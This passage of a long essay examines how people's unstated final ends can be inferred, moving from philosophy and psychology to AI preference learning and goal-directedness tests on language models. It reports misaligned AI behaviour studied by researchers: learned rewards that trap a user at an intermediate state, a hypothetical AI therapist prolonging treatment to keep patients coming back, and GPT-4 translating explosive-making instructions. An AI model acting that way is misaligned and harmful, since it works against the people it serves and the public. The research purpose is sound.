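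Psychologists sometimes mean a different kind of degree. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose that an activity is more intrinsically motivated the more people experience it and its goal as one thing. Someone on a stroll may find it odd to be asked what the stroll is for. Fishbach and Woolley apply the same idea to opioid addiction, arguing that patients who first take a drug to relieve pain become addicted when they can no longer separate the drug from feeling well.

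This continuum describes how an activity seems to the person doing it, which may not match why they do it. Saving and being safe may feel like the same thing to Walter, yet he might stop saving as soon as he believed the nursing home would look after him. The continuum still helps explain why people struggle to state their ends. If Walter cannot separate the money from the safety it used to bring, he will find it hard to say which he wants.

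The idea that a person keeps the same terminal goals for life is much harder to defend. Some goals, such as avoiding pain, may last from birth to death. But Kate did not want to be a surgeon as a small child, and the mother in Allport's example did not always love her son. So an investigator who discovers what people want at 20 can't assume they will want the same things at 70.

People can make this mistake about themselves. When Walter said at 30 that he was saving for his old age, he was right. At 70 he gives the same answer. It is no longer true, but he may not have noticed because he has been saving in the same way all along.

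## The music student: whether putting an end into words finds it or creates it

Some people, unlike Walter, face the question of what they want before they can answer it. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard, who questioned Robin Hanson about hidden motives, describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. A review of the book in The Philosophical Quarterly calls the student Gina. She doesn't much value classical music yet, but she has caught glimpses of what is good about it and is dissatisfied with her own taste. She hopes to gain something from the class but cannot say what, because if she could, she would already value it.

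When a friend asks Gina why she is taking the class, she says she wants to get something out of the music. When he asks what, she has no answer. She may already have an end that the right questions would help her state. Or she may have one only after she has learned to describe it, in which case anyone who gets an answer from her now is helping her make it up.

### Wanting something she does not yet understand

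Callard calls what Gina is doing aspiration, which means working to care about something new. Callard contrasts it with ambition, in which people pursue something whose value they already grasp. A classmate who wants only an A is ambitious, because he already knows what an A is worth to him.

Gina cannot yet go to a concert for the sake of the music, as a music lover does. She may have to promise herself chocolate for sitting through a whole symphony. Yet if someone offered her the chocolate without the symphony, she would think he had missed the point. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), an earlier chapter by Callard, introduces the term "proleptic reason" for reasons like hers. Someone with a proleptic reason acts for the sake of a value she knows she cannot yet fully appreciate. Her reason combines something that appeals to her now, such as the chocolate, with the value she expects to understand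 later. The blog Esoteric Revue (2018) quotes a passage in which Callard calls such "bad" reasons "placeholders" for the real one.

In the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Gina's new values follow from the ones she already has, she is only working out what she valued all along. If they don't, nothing she now values could have led her to them, so the change is not her own doing. Callard responds by explaining the earlier values by the later ones. Gina's clumsy efforts in September make sense as steps towards the love of music she is trying to reach, much as a child's scribbles make sense as early attempts at writing. She must already have some grasp of the end, since otherwise the chocolate would do just as well, but that grasp is incomplete, since she still has something to learn. It is immature, which Callard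 distinguishes from being mistaken.

Wolfson (2024) objects in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's students have no actual desire for their pursuits, only intellectual respect for them. On a simpler account, Gina has an ordinary desire. She may have loved ten seconds of a Schubert song, or she may believe her friends when they say there is something wonderful to hear. Then she has a terminal goal, to hear whatever her friends hear, which she can state only by pointing, like the person in love who has no word for it. This seems enough to explain why she signs up. Callard's account adds that Gina's idea of the goal will change as she learns, so "whatever my friends hear" may turn out to describe it badly.

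### How Gina could find out what she wants

Whether Gina could discover her end by thinking about it depends on how people know what they want. One old answer is that they observe their own minds. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, quotes John Locke's comparison of self-knowledge to an "internal Sense". Later philosophers developed this into the idea of a scanner that detects the mind's own states. On this view, Gina's end could exist unnoticed until she looked for it, and she would only be reporting it when she put it into words.

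Byrne objects that if people detected their own mental states with an inner scanner, the scanner should sometimes break. A person with a broken scanner might reason normally and scratch her shin like anyone else, but have to infer from the scratching that she probably had an itch. Nobody seems to be in this position. The objection is weaker for complicated wants than for itches, because people do sometimes learn what they want by noticing what they do.

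Byrne thinks people usually find out what they want by looking outward. When a companion asks whether he wants to go to the Indian restaurant across the street or the sushi bar across town, he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, not about his own mind. He proposes that people follow a rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. The option need not be the best one, since he may want sushi too even if he prefers curry. The best option is not always desirable either. Dinner with a tedious companion may be the best thing to do, all things considered, even if he doesn't want it.

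Richard Moran also thinks that people answer "do I want this?" by asking whether it is worth wanting, but he gives the answer a larger role. Lawlor (2009) explains in *Knowing What One Wants* that, for Moran, a person who knows her desire in the ordinary way has made up her mind about it in light of her reasons. On his view, Gina would form the desire, or form it again, by deciding that music is worth wanting.

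People often see that something is desirable but don't want it, which is a problem for the idea that they learn what they want by looking outward. Byrne gives the example of lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride would cheer him up but not wanting to go. He replies that his rule has exceptions. He intends to stay on the sofa even though he sees nothing desirable about staying, and if he really wanted to ride, he would get up. He therefore doesn't conclude that he wants to ride.

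This exception doesn't help with Gina, who is already in the concert hall. Her friends have convinced her that symphonies are well worth hearing, so by Byrne's rule she should conclude that she wants to hear one, even while the one she is hearing sends her to sleep. *Knowing Our Desires* explains such cases by how people formed their opinion. A dentist can persuade a patient that flossing is desirable without giving the patient any desire to floss. Webber (2016) raises a related objection, that Moran's account can cover desires only if people already have some other way of knowing them.

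Lawlor thinks that people often find out what they want by interpreting their own promptings. In her example, Katherine is watching her small son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. In the following weeks, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She asks herself what is causing these thoughts and tries out an answer: "I think I want another child." But if she notices that every child she imagines is just like her son, she may conclude that this answer doesn't fit and that she really wants to have him over again.

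Lawlor describes two signs that Katherine has identified her desire. The first is that the desire explains why her mind keeps returning to these images. The second is that the images change once she accepts it, with hope replacing envy and "how might we?" replacing "do I want this?". Neither sign is conclusive, and Lawlor warns that some people will accept almost any answer to settle the question.

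Moran would object that if Katherine merely infers her desire and sees no reason for it, the desire may as well be somebody else's. Lawlor replies that he confuses what Katherine wants with what she ought to want. She can find out that she wants another child however unreasonable it would be to have one.

Gina has promptings of her own to interpret, such as the way she keeps replaying the slow movement of a quartet and skipping the rest. But she cannot tell from Lawlor's signs whether the desire was there before she looked. Katherine tries on her desire by keeping the old baby clothes and imagining the night feeds. After a few weeks she may want a child because she has been living as if she did, and her imagination would change in the same way as if she had wanted one all along.

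### Words that shape what they describe

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks describing a feeling normally helps to shape it. In the passages Lawlor quotes, he argues that people's understanding of their emotions is part of what makes those emotions what they are, and that desires are bound up with emotions. A man who wants to hide may come to see that he is ashamed and wants his pride back. He could not want this without some idea of dignity and respect. Taylor thinks a new description changes a feeling only if the person comes to "see-feel" that it is right.

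Suppose Gina's teacher explains how a composer builds tension by delaying the chord that listeners expect. She begins to hear the tension, and then she wants the chord. She could hardly have wanted it in September, when the passage was just noise to her. The teacher's words gave her something new to want, but only because the music really does delay the chord. If he had called the passage jolly, she would not have come to hear it that way.

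Baker makes a similar claim about the strength of desires. When people ask themselves what they most want to do, their answer is sometimes true partly because they gave it.

An end can also be vague without being hidden. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*, and in the 1970s David Wiggins explained how deliberation about ends could work. Someone who wants a satisfying career or an interesting holiday usually knows that they want it, but finds it hard to decide what would count as one. Henry Richardson developed this idea, which he called specification, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994).

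Suppose Gina wants a good career, and after much thought decides that for her this means teaching small children in a town by the sea. Teaching there would be a constitutive end, as a two-mile run is for someone who wants exercise. Richardson requires that whatever satisfies the specific end also satisfies the original end, and that the added details are relevant to the original end. He thinks people should choose the details that fit best with their other ends.

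Before Gina had done all this thinking, an interviewer who said she secretly wanted to teach by the sea would have been wrong, because nothing in her mind yet favoured it over nursing in the mountains. The same is true of the man who says he wants a change. But people do not accept just any way of making a vague end definite. If a careers adviser suggests accountancy and Gina says "no, not that", she is probably reacting to something that was there before the adviser spoke. A vague end rules out some answers and leaves others open, so a person who makes it definite may be partly discovering what she wants and partly choosing it.

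### Jam and posters

Psychologists have found that asking people for reasons can change even simple preferences, such as those about jam, which seem less likely to be vague. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' opinions of five strawberry jams with those of experts. The magazine Consumer Reports had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, according to the science video publisher JoVE. After tasting them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. All the students then rated the jams.

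The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, reports that students' ratings of the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55 if they had not analysed the jams, but at only 0.11 if they had. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons concentrate on whatever comes to mind, such as how chunky a jam is, and then base their opinion on it. In a second study, of 243 students, they asked some to analyse their reasons for liking various college courses and others to evaluate every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

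Newell and Shanks point out that most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may not have remembered each one clearly. Five students who wrote about each jam right after tasting it agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to show much. Students may also have tried to match their ratings to what they had just written. A filmed version by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel shows correlations of nearly 0.6 without reasons and less than 0.2 with them, but it is a teaching demonstration rather than an independent replication.

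A student can like a jam that experts despise without being mistaken about what she likes, so in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people judge their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Before rating the posters, 22 women wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

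Of the women who had not given reasons for their opinions, 20 of 21 chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, a researcher called the women to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a combined scale with an average of zero, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

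The women found about twice as many things to like as to dislike in the humorous posters, and their ratings closely followed what they had written. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a Monet is harder to praise in words than a funny cat poster. The women adopted the opinion their words implied, and their usual taste returned when they forgot what they had written.

This explanation does not fit all the results. Women who gave reasons and still chose an art poster should have been about as happy with it as those who gave none, but they scored −0.10 against 0.23. With only 14 and 19 women in these groups, the difference may be due to chance. If it is not, giving reasons can make people less happy with a poster even when it does not change which kind they choose.

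In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also found that too much thinking makes preferences less consistent. Some caution is reasonable, because an experiment with almost 400 people did not support a bolder claim by Dijksterhuis, that people make complex decisions better when distracted from thinking about them.

People can even acquire a preference by explaining a choice they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment that, like the one by Johansson and his colleagues, used swapped photographs of faces. After people explained their supposed choice, their ratings shifted towards the face the researchers had led them to believe they had picked.

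None of these experiments closely resembles Gina's class, where she will spend months learning to listen. *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories* describes a closer case. Training that encouraged people to reflect on music made them like songs from their less preferred styles more, but did not increase their liking for a song in their favourite style. If reflection had simply confused people about their tastes, their liking for the favourite style should have shifted too. So reflection can also develop a taste, and not everyone who looks for reasons is like the woman who talks herself into a cat poster.

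### Had she wanted it all along?

Suppose that in December Gina says, "I want to hear how a piece of music holds together." If she had this end before the class, it should explain things she did before anyone taught her to put it into words. Perhaps she took pop songs apart on a keyboard at 15, and reread detective novels to see where the author had hidden the clues. If the end explains choices that her other known ends don't, she probably had it already. Callard tells a similar story in *Philosophy Not Working for You?*, an interview in Miller's Book Review. After other philosophers had refuted her dissertation on weakness of will, she realised that her topic "all along" had been aspiration.

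However, people are good at finding such patterns in their own past, and the passers-by who chose the stockings show how easily a plausible reason comes to mind. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people may learn their preferences partly by rationalising what they have done. Gina's new end will fit her past if she built it to fit. We would have better evidence that she found the end if it also explained something she had not been thinking about, such as which library books she renewed last year. As Callard describes the student, there is little to explain. Before the class she mostly left classical music alone, and a vague wish to get something out of it explains her enrolling just as well as a wish to hear how it holds together.

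Separate inquiries should also lead to the same end. Gina's friend could ask what she would miss most if she went deaf, while someone else looked at which recordings she plays alone. They would have to work independently, because an interviewer who keeps asking "why?" can prompt people to invent an answer, and two interviewers with the same theory may prompt the same one. Agreement from Gina's classmates would not be enough either, since they all learned to talk about music from the same teacher. If the recordings she plays alone are all slow and sad, with nothing else in common, she may want consolation and have learned to call it structure.

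These inquiries would probably have produced different answers in September. Gina might have told her friend that she wanted to be cultured and her teacher that she wanted to hear what other people hear. We would expect such differences from someone whose end is still vague. If the answers match in December, she probably has the end by then, but she may have acquired it in October.

Finally, an answer that Gina made up on the spot should fade, as the liking for humorous posters seems to have done. If she leaves the class and a year later still chooses concerts for how the pieces hold together, her answer was more than a product of the question. But this cannot show that she had the end before she enrolled, because aspiration, if it succeeds, also produces a love of music that may last for life, just as Kate went on wanting to be a surgeon. And if Gina's interest fades, she may have had the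 end and lost it.

The most useful evidence would therefore come from before the class. In September, Gina could listen to 20 unfamiliar pieces and mark the ones she wanted to hear again, without giving reasons. If she mostly marked the tightly constructed ones, she probably already had some version of her end. If Callard is right about students like her, she would be more likely to reject a few pieces firmly and find it hard to choose among the rest.

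## Alice's vegetables: reading ends from choices

If Gina marked pieces of music without giving reasons, her explanations could not change her taste. But a choice without a reason can fit more than one end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine a woman called Alice whose AI assistant learns what she wants from her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health.

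The assistant needs to know why Alice eats vegetables. It should cook them more often if she enjoys them, but find her a healthier ice cream if she is looking after her health.

Machine-learning researchers describe the difference with two functions. A reward function gives each state, or situation, a number for how good it is in itself. A value function gives each state the reward someone can expect from then on. Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast between the utility of an outcome and the expected utility of an action.

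Suppose Alice compares dinners by adding the pleasure of eating to the benefit she expects later. Both accounts of her can produce the same totals:

| | Vegetables | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Alice enjoys vegetables | 3 now + 0 later = 3 | 1 now + 0 later = 1 |
| Alice wants to be healthy | −1 now + 4 later = 3 | 2 now − 1 later = 1 |

Watching Alice eat for another month would not show which account is right. In the usual model of choice, she takes the vegetables with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two totals. Since d is 2 on both accounts, she takes the vegetables about 88 per cent of the time on either one.

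### A day at the airport

Treating a means as slightly good in itself could encourage the assistant to do things the way Alice would, but Marklund and colleagues give an example in which it leads to the worst possible result.

The example has a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a terminal state with a large reward, M. Suppose these are a day at home, a day at the airport and a day on the beach. Each day at home, a traveller who tries to leave has a small chance of reaching the airport. From the airport, she can go to the beach the next day or stay there. After one day on the beach, she always goes home.

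Suppose M is 20 and the chance of leaving home is 1 in 100. A traveller who always tries to move on spends, on average, 100 days at home, one at the airport and one on the beach. She collects −1 + 20 = 19 over 102 days, or about 0.19 a day, which is the highest possible average. The lowest is −1 a day, from staying at the airport.

Now suppose the assistant has every reward right except the airport's, which it sets at M/20 = 1 instead of −1. It still counts the beach as 20 times better than the airport. It calculates that the same journeys earn 1 + 20 = 21 over 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while staying at the airport earns 1 a day. If it plans Alice's life to maximise the average daily reward, it will keep her at the airport for ever, and her true average will be −1. Any value for the airport above about 0.2 would have the same effect.

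The small mistake matters so much because the beach is hard to get back to and the airport is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever both conditions hold. They imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively, for whom holding off for one minute is a step towards a cure. If the AI counts this step as good in itself, it might have a patient repeat it indefinitely, because a patient who recovers will stop coming.

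Unlike Walter, who may really have come to want money for its own sake, Alice doesn't want to be at the airport at all.

### How the airport gets its reward

Programs can easily pick up this mistake from the people who train them. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and say which clip they prefer. The program then looks for the reward function that best explains their answers, assuming they judged each clip only by the rewards within it.

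Suppose two clips start at home, and one ends at the airport while the other ends at home. Someone who wants to get to the beach will prefer the clip that ends at the airport, because the beach is one step away from there, and the program will infer from this preference that the person likes being at airports.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this method recovers the value function instead of the reward function, apart from a constant added to every state, under four conditions. People must judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, both clips in each pair must show a single step from the same state, the comparisons must link all the states together, and there must be unlimited data. Since both clips start in the same state, the reward for that state cancels out, leaving only the difference in value between the states where they end.

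In the airport example, the result looks like this, with home set to zero:

| | True reward | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
| Airport | −1 | 18.6 |
| Beach | 20 | 19.8 |

With longer clips, the program would learn a mixture of reward and value. A mixture of 93 per cent reward and 7 per cent value would still keep Alice at the airport.

Something similar has happened in practice. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. To complete the level in Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

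Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had already proposed estimating reward and value separately as a remedy. They simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two preferred different routes. The method recovered their shared goal from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards.

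The method learned faster when both routes ended in the same place, because the value of that place then cancelled out. The assistant could do the same by offering Alice two dinners that she believes are equally healthy. If she still takes the vegetables, she probably likes them. This is Batson's elimination test in another form. But the simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed, and real people may not.

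### Alice upside down

So far, we have assumed that Alice is fairly good at getting what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer could learn without this assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including her skills and biases. They also suppose that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

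Even this is not enough. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour. Here are three accounts of Alice's dinner:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables (1) more than ice cream (0) | Takes whatever she wants most | Vegetables |
| Ice cream (0) more than vegetables (−1) | Takes whatever she wants least | Vegetables |
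| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule to eat vegetables | Vegetables |

Batson compared his problem to one equation with two unknowns, and here the unknowns are Alice's wants and her competence. The second and third accounts sound absurd, but nothing she does counts against them.

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out, and argue that this does not favour the sensible account. Any complete account must contain enough information to reproduce everything Alice does. The account on which she wants nothing contains little else, so it is about as short as an account can be. A sensible account can be reversed by putting one minus sign in front of her wants and another in front of her way of choosing, which makes it barely longer.

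They also argue that a sensible account would be longer than the empty one, because it would have to specify all of Alice's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of Alice would need to include how strong the effect is for her, and why.

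This part of the argument is a conjecture, and one weakness is that a long account can still be the shortest way to generate the facts. The laws of physics, for example, are long but much shorter than a list of everything that has ever happened. If Alice's behaviour comes from her wants and biases, describing them might be the shortest way to describe what she does. Simplicity would then count against the account on which she wants nothing, but hardly against the upside-down account, which is longer only by two minus signs. Even that difference could disappear in a programming language that described wants as penalties instead of rewards.

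We can predict Alice's dinner equally well with either account, but an assistant needs the right one to help her. If it believed the upside-down account, it would give her only ice cream.

There may still be a fact about what Alice wants. On the causal account of ultimate desires, the three versions of her differ in what goes on in her head, even though they eat the same dinner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer needs more than her behaviour to work out what she wants. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions just by watching each other.

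### Watching Alice somewhere else

The most common assumption is that people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists and machine-learning researchers separately developed similar ways of using this assumption to infer preferences from choices. Economists have used data on how Danes buy and sell cars to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars. Researchers used data from 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want in a route, and improved the quality of the service's routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

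But more than one reward function can explain the same choices, even if people choose perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes which changes to the reward function leave choices the same when the observer sees only one environment. We can add a bonus for being in a state, as long as we subtract the next state's bonus, discounted because it comes later. Over a lifetime, these bonuses cancel out except for the one for the starting state, which no choice can affect. So behaviour stays the same, and more data from the same environment will not reveal the change.

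This freedom lets us redescribe a means as an end. Suppose eating vegetables always makes Alice healthy the next day, and a day of health is worth 10 to her on the day and 9 the day before. We could instead say that eating vegetables is worth 9 in itself and health is worth nothing. Both accounts predict the same dinners as long as vegetables keep making her healthy.

A different environment can separate them, such as one where Alice can buy ice cream she believes is as healthy as vegetables. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an observer who could watch a perfectly rational person in every possible environment would remove this kind of ambiguity. But even that observer could not distinguish the upside-down Alice from the ordinary one, because the two behave identically in every environment.

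Varying someone's environment is therefore a good way to tell their means from their ends, if we already know they are fairly sensible. Batson used this method when he let some women leave Elaine behind, and Walter's niece would be using it if she offered him a guaranteed income. Batson had to assume that the women were not trying to bring about what they least wanted, but few people would object to that.

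### Allowing for mistakes

People are generally sensible but make mistakes, and an observer who doesn't allow for those mistakes will interpret them as preferences. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tended not to notice ice. Ice made their cars slip sideways 40 per cent of the time, and they lost points for hitting traffic cones or parked cars. An observer who assumed the drivers had seen the ice might conclude that they liked driving on it.

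Banerjee and colleagues fitted a standard model that could explain the driving this way, by adding a bonus for ice, but it reproduced the driving poorly. The original driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly avoided one and sometimes never reached its destination. So a mistake can produce behaviour that no simple liking would explain.

They then estimated how strongly 1,000 simulated drivers tended to overlook different objects. This worked well for ice and cones, and less well for parked cars. However, the method started from the drivers' true rewards, or ends, and used them to infer the drivers' mistakes. Someone looking for an unstated end knows neither the end nor the mistakes.

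*More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some apparently irrational behaviour to poor memory. If Alice buys ice cream when she already has three tubs in the freezer, she may have forgotten about them. An assistant that knew how forgetful she was could remind her, instead of concluding that she wants four tubs.

We can also assume a limit on the size of people's mistakes without assuming what kind they make. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. They keep every reward function under which nobody exceeds that person's limit. Adding another person can only shrink this set, and if the people are varied enough, it can narrow towards the right rewards even if none of them acts perfectly.

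A strict enough limit excludes the upside-down Alice, who falls as far short as anyone could. But the Alice who wants nothing still passes, because she cannot fall short if every state is equally good to her. Kim and colleagues therefore need further conditions to exclude reward functions like hers. The limits also have to come from somewhere other than Alice's behaviour, because we cannot tell from it how badly she is doing until we know what she is trying to do.

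Perhaps a program could learn how wants relate to behaviour from people whose wants are already known. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that learned to infer simulated people's desires and beliefs from the paths they took, with the simulator supplying the right answers during training. The paper does not argue that behaviour alone would be enough, and the program can choose only from a fixed list of goals and beliefs. Nobody could supply the right answer for the father who runs his daughter's baseball team, and his real end might not be on the list.

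### Asking Alice why

The assistant could also just ask. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. If the trainer always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, the robot may learn to look for red. If the trainer also gives a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", the robot can learn that size mattered.

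Their method splits the program's description of each clip into a part that matches the stated reason and a part that does not, then trains the program to explain the preference by the matching part. They tested it on simulated tasks by swapping the colours. In one picking task, a program trained only on preferences chose correctly 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. A program also given reasons chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons.

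*Masked IRL* (2025) uses instructions in a similar way. Someone who shows a robot arm how to move a cup may steer it around a laptop without the robot learning why. The instruction "Stay away from my laptop" identifies the relevant part of the scene. If an instruction is vague, the method uses the demonstration to interpret it. This approach needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language.

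These results show how much a true reason can add to what a choice reveals. But Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons automatically from the rewards they had programmed in, so the reasons were always relevant. They acknowledge that reasons from real people may be unreliable. The passers-by, for example, would have told a robot to choose stockings by quality, even though the four pairs were identical.

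Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to the reasons Alice gives, because speaking is behaviour. If Alice did the opposite of what she wants, and she wanted the assistant to know that she doesn't like vegetables, she would say that she does. To learn anything from her answer, the assistant must assume that she usually tries to tell the truth and often succeeds. That assumption is reasonable for most people, but less reasonable when they describe their motives than when they describe the size of a box.

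The assistant can at least check whether Alice's reason explains anything else she does. If she says she eats vegetables for her health, but ignores her doctor, never exercises and picks the vegetables out of a pie to eat first, she probably just likes them.

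## The key without a door: means and ends in language models

The problem of working out what Alice wants also arises for the program that assists her. Many assistants run on language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions and choose actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, behaves when it comes across a means that it doesn't need.

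The model had to navigate a maze one square at a time. It received the whole maze as a grid of symbols, with A for its position, G for the goal, K for a key and D for a locked door. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

In one kind of maze, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs, and 75 per cent of its moves that were not on a shortest route took it towards the key. A third kind of maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key 67.3 per cent of the time.

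The choice between the two routes is the clearest sign of a pull towards the key, because a model that ignored the key should have taken each route about half the time. The model probably did not just favour one side, since rotating or reflecting ordinary mazes made no detectable difference to how well it did. The 75 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because almost any wrong move will be towards a key that lies in the opposite direction from the goal. The model also made few wrong moves in the mazes without a door, where 97.2 per cent of its moves were on a shortest route.

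### Why the model goes to the key

The model behaves as if it has a weak liking for keys. Someone who slightly enjoyed collecting keys would always take one they needed, usually take one that was on their way, and occasionally make a detour for one. If the model does like keys, a means may have become an end, as money did for Walter. Any such change must have happened in training rather than during a run, because the mazes with useless keys never had a door.

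Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. Keys in games are nearly always worth having, so a model trained on text about games might head for one out of something like habit, without having a goal that the key serves.

The model may also have misread the task. The instructions explain at length how keys and doors work, and include the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door." They also show an example maze with both. A person who had just read them might easily assume the key mattered and fetch it before noticing there was no door.

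Researchers could test these explanations by changing the instructions. If they deleted the passage about doors and the model stopped collecting useless keys, it had probably misread the task. If they kept the passage but called the object a sock, a model that had misread the task should still collect it, while one that collected keys because of their role in games should not.

Researchers could tell a habit from an end by putting the key behind a wall, so that the model had to move away from the key to reach it. A model with the key as an end should plan the longer route at least sometimes, while one acting from habit might turn aside only when the key was close.

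### What an action is meant to achieve

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that applies to programs as well as people. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In their example, a woman waters her plants, which makes them grow. Suppose growing plants are worth 5 to her and the effort of watering subtracts 1. Watering is then worth 4, and staying on the sofa while the plants die is worth 0. If the plants were sure to grow even without her watering them, staying on the sofa would be worth 5, which is at least as good as 4, so she intended the plants to grow.

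Watering also makes the path muddy. If the path were sure to get muddy anyway, staying on the sofa would still be worth nothing to her, and she would still water the plants. So the mud is a side effect, even if she foresaw it.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. To cover such cases, the full definition of intention uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if they all happened anyway, would make keeping the money just as good. Her gift also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but the newsletter is not in the set, so she did not intend to receive it.

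The definition covers means as well as ends, as Ward and colleagues meant it to. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. If any of these things were sure to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step, so by this definition it intends all of them. Showing that someone intended an outcome therefore does not show that they wanted it for its own sake.

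Finding the terminal goal takes another step, the elimination test. Suppose two gardeners grow tomatoes. One only wants to eat them, and the other only wants to watch the plants grow. We can guarantee first the growth and then the tomatoes:

| | If the plants would grow without her | If a neighbour would give her tomatoes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to eat tomatoes | Stops watering | Stops watering |
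| Wants to watch plants grow | Stops watering | Keeps watering |

The first guarantee shows that both women intend the plants to grow, but only the second shows which of them wants this for the sake of the tomatoes.

The maze with no door resembles the second guarantee. By removing the door, the researchers gave the model what the key was for, as the neighbour gives the gardener her tomatoes. In 83 of 100 runs, the model left the key alone, which suggests that the key was mostly a means. In the other 17, it may have wanted the key anyway or gone to it from habit. If it believed it still needed the key, getting the key was an intended means even in those runs, because intentions depend on beliefs.

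### Testing intentions from outside

Nobody can look up how much a model values each outcome, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, in which an observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system acts differently.

"Do People Have Terminal Goals They Cannot State? Inferring Final Ends from Reasons and Behaviour" applies this to a program that other researchers had trained to play a video game. During training, the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of the program, it still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin therefore could not fully explain why it had been running there.

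Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user said "monkey", it began steering them towards "banana". By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say both words, although "monkey" was only a means to "banana".

The test can also give a strange result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence, which named the explosive, may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, or give more weight to avoiding harm. A guarantee reveals what an action was for only if it changes nothing else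 that matters. This is hard to ensure with a language model, because the guarantee has to be part of the prompt.

### Asking a model for its goal

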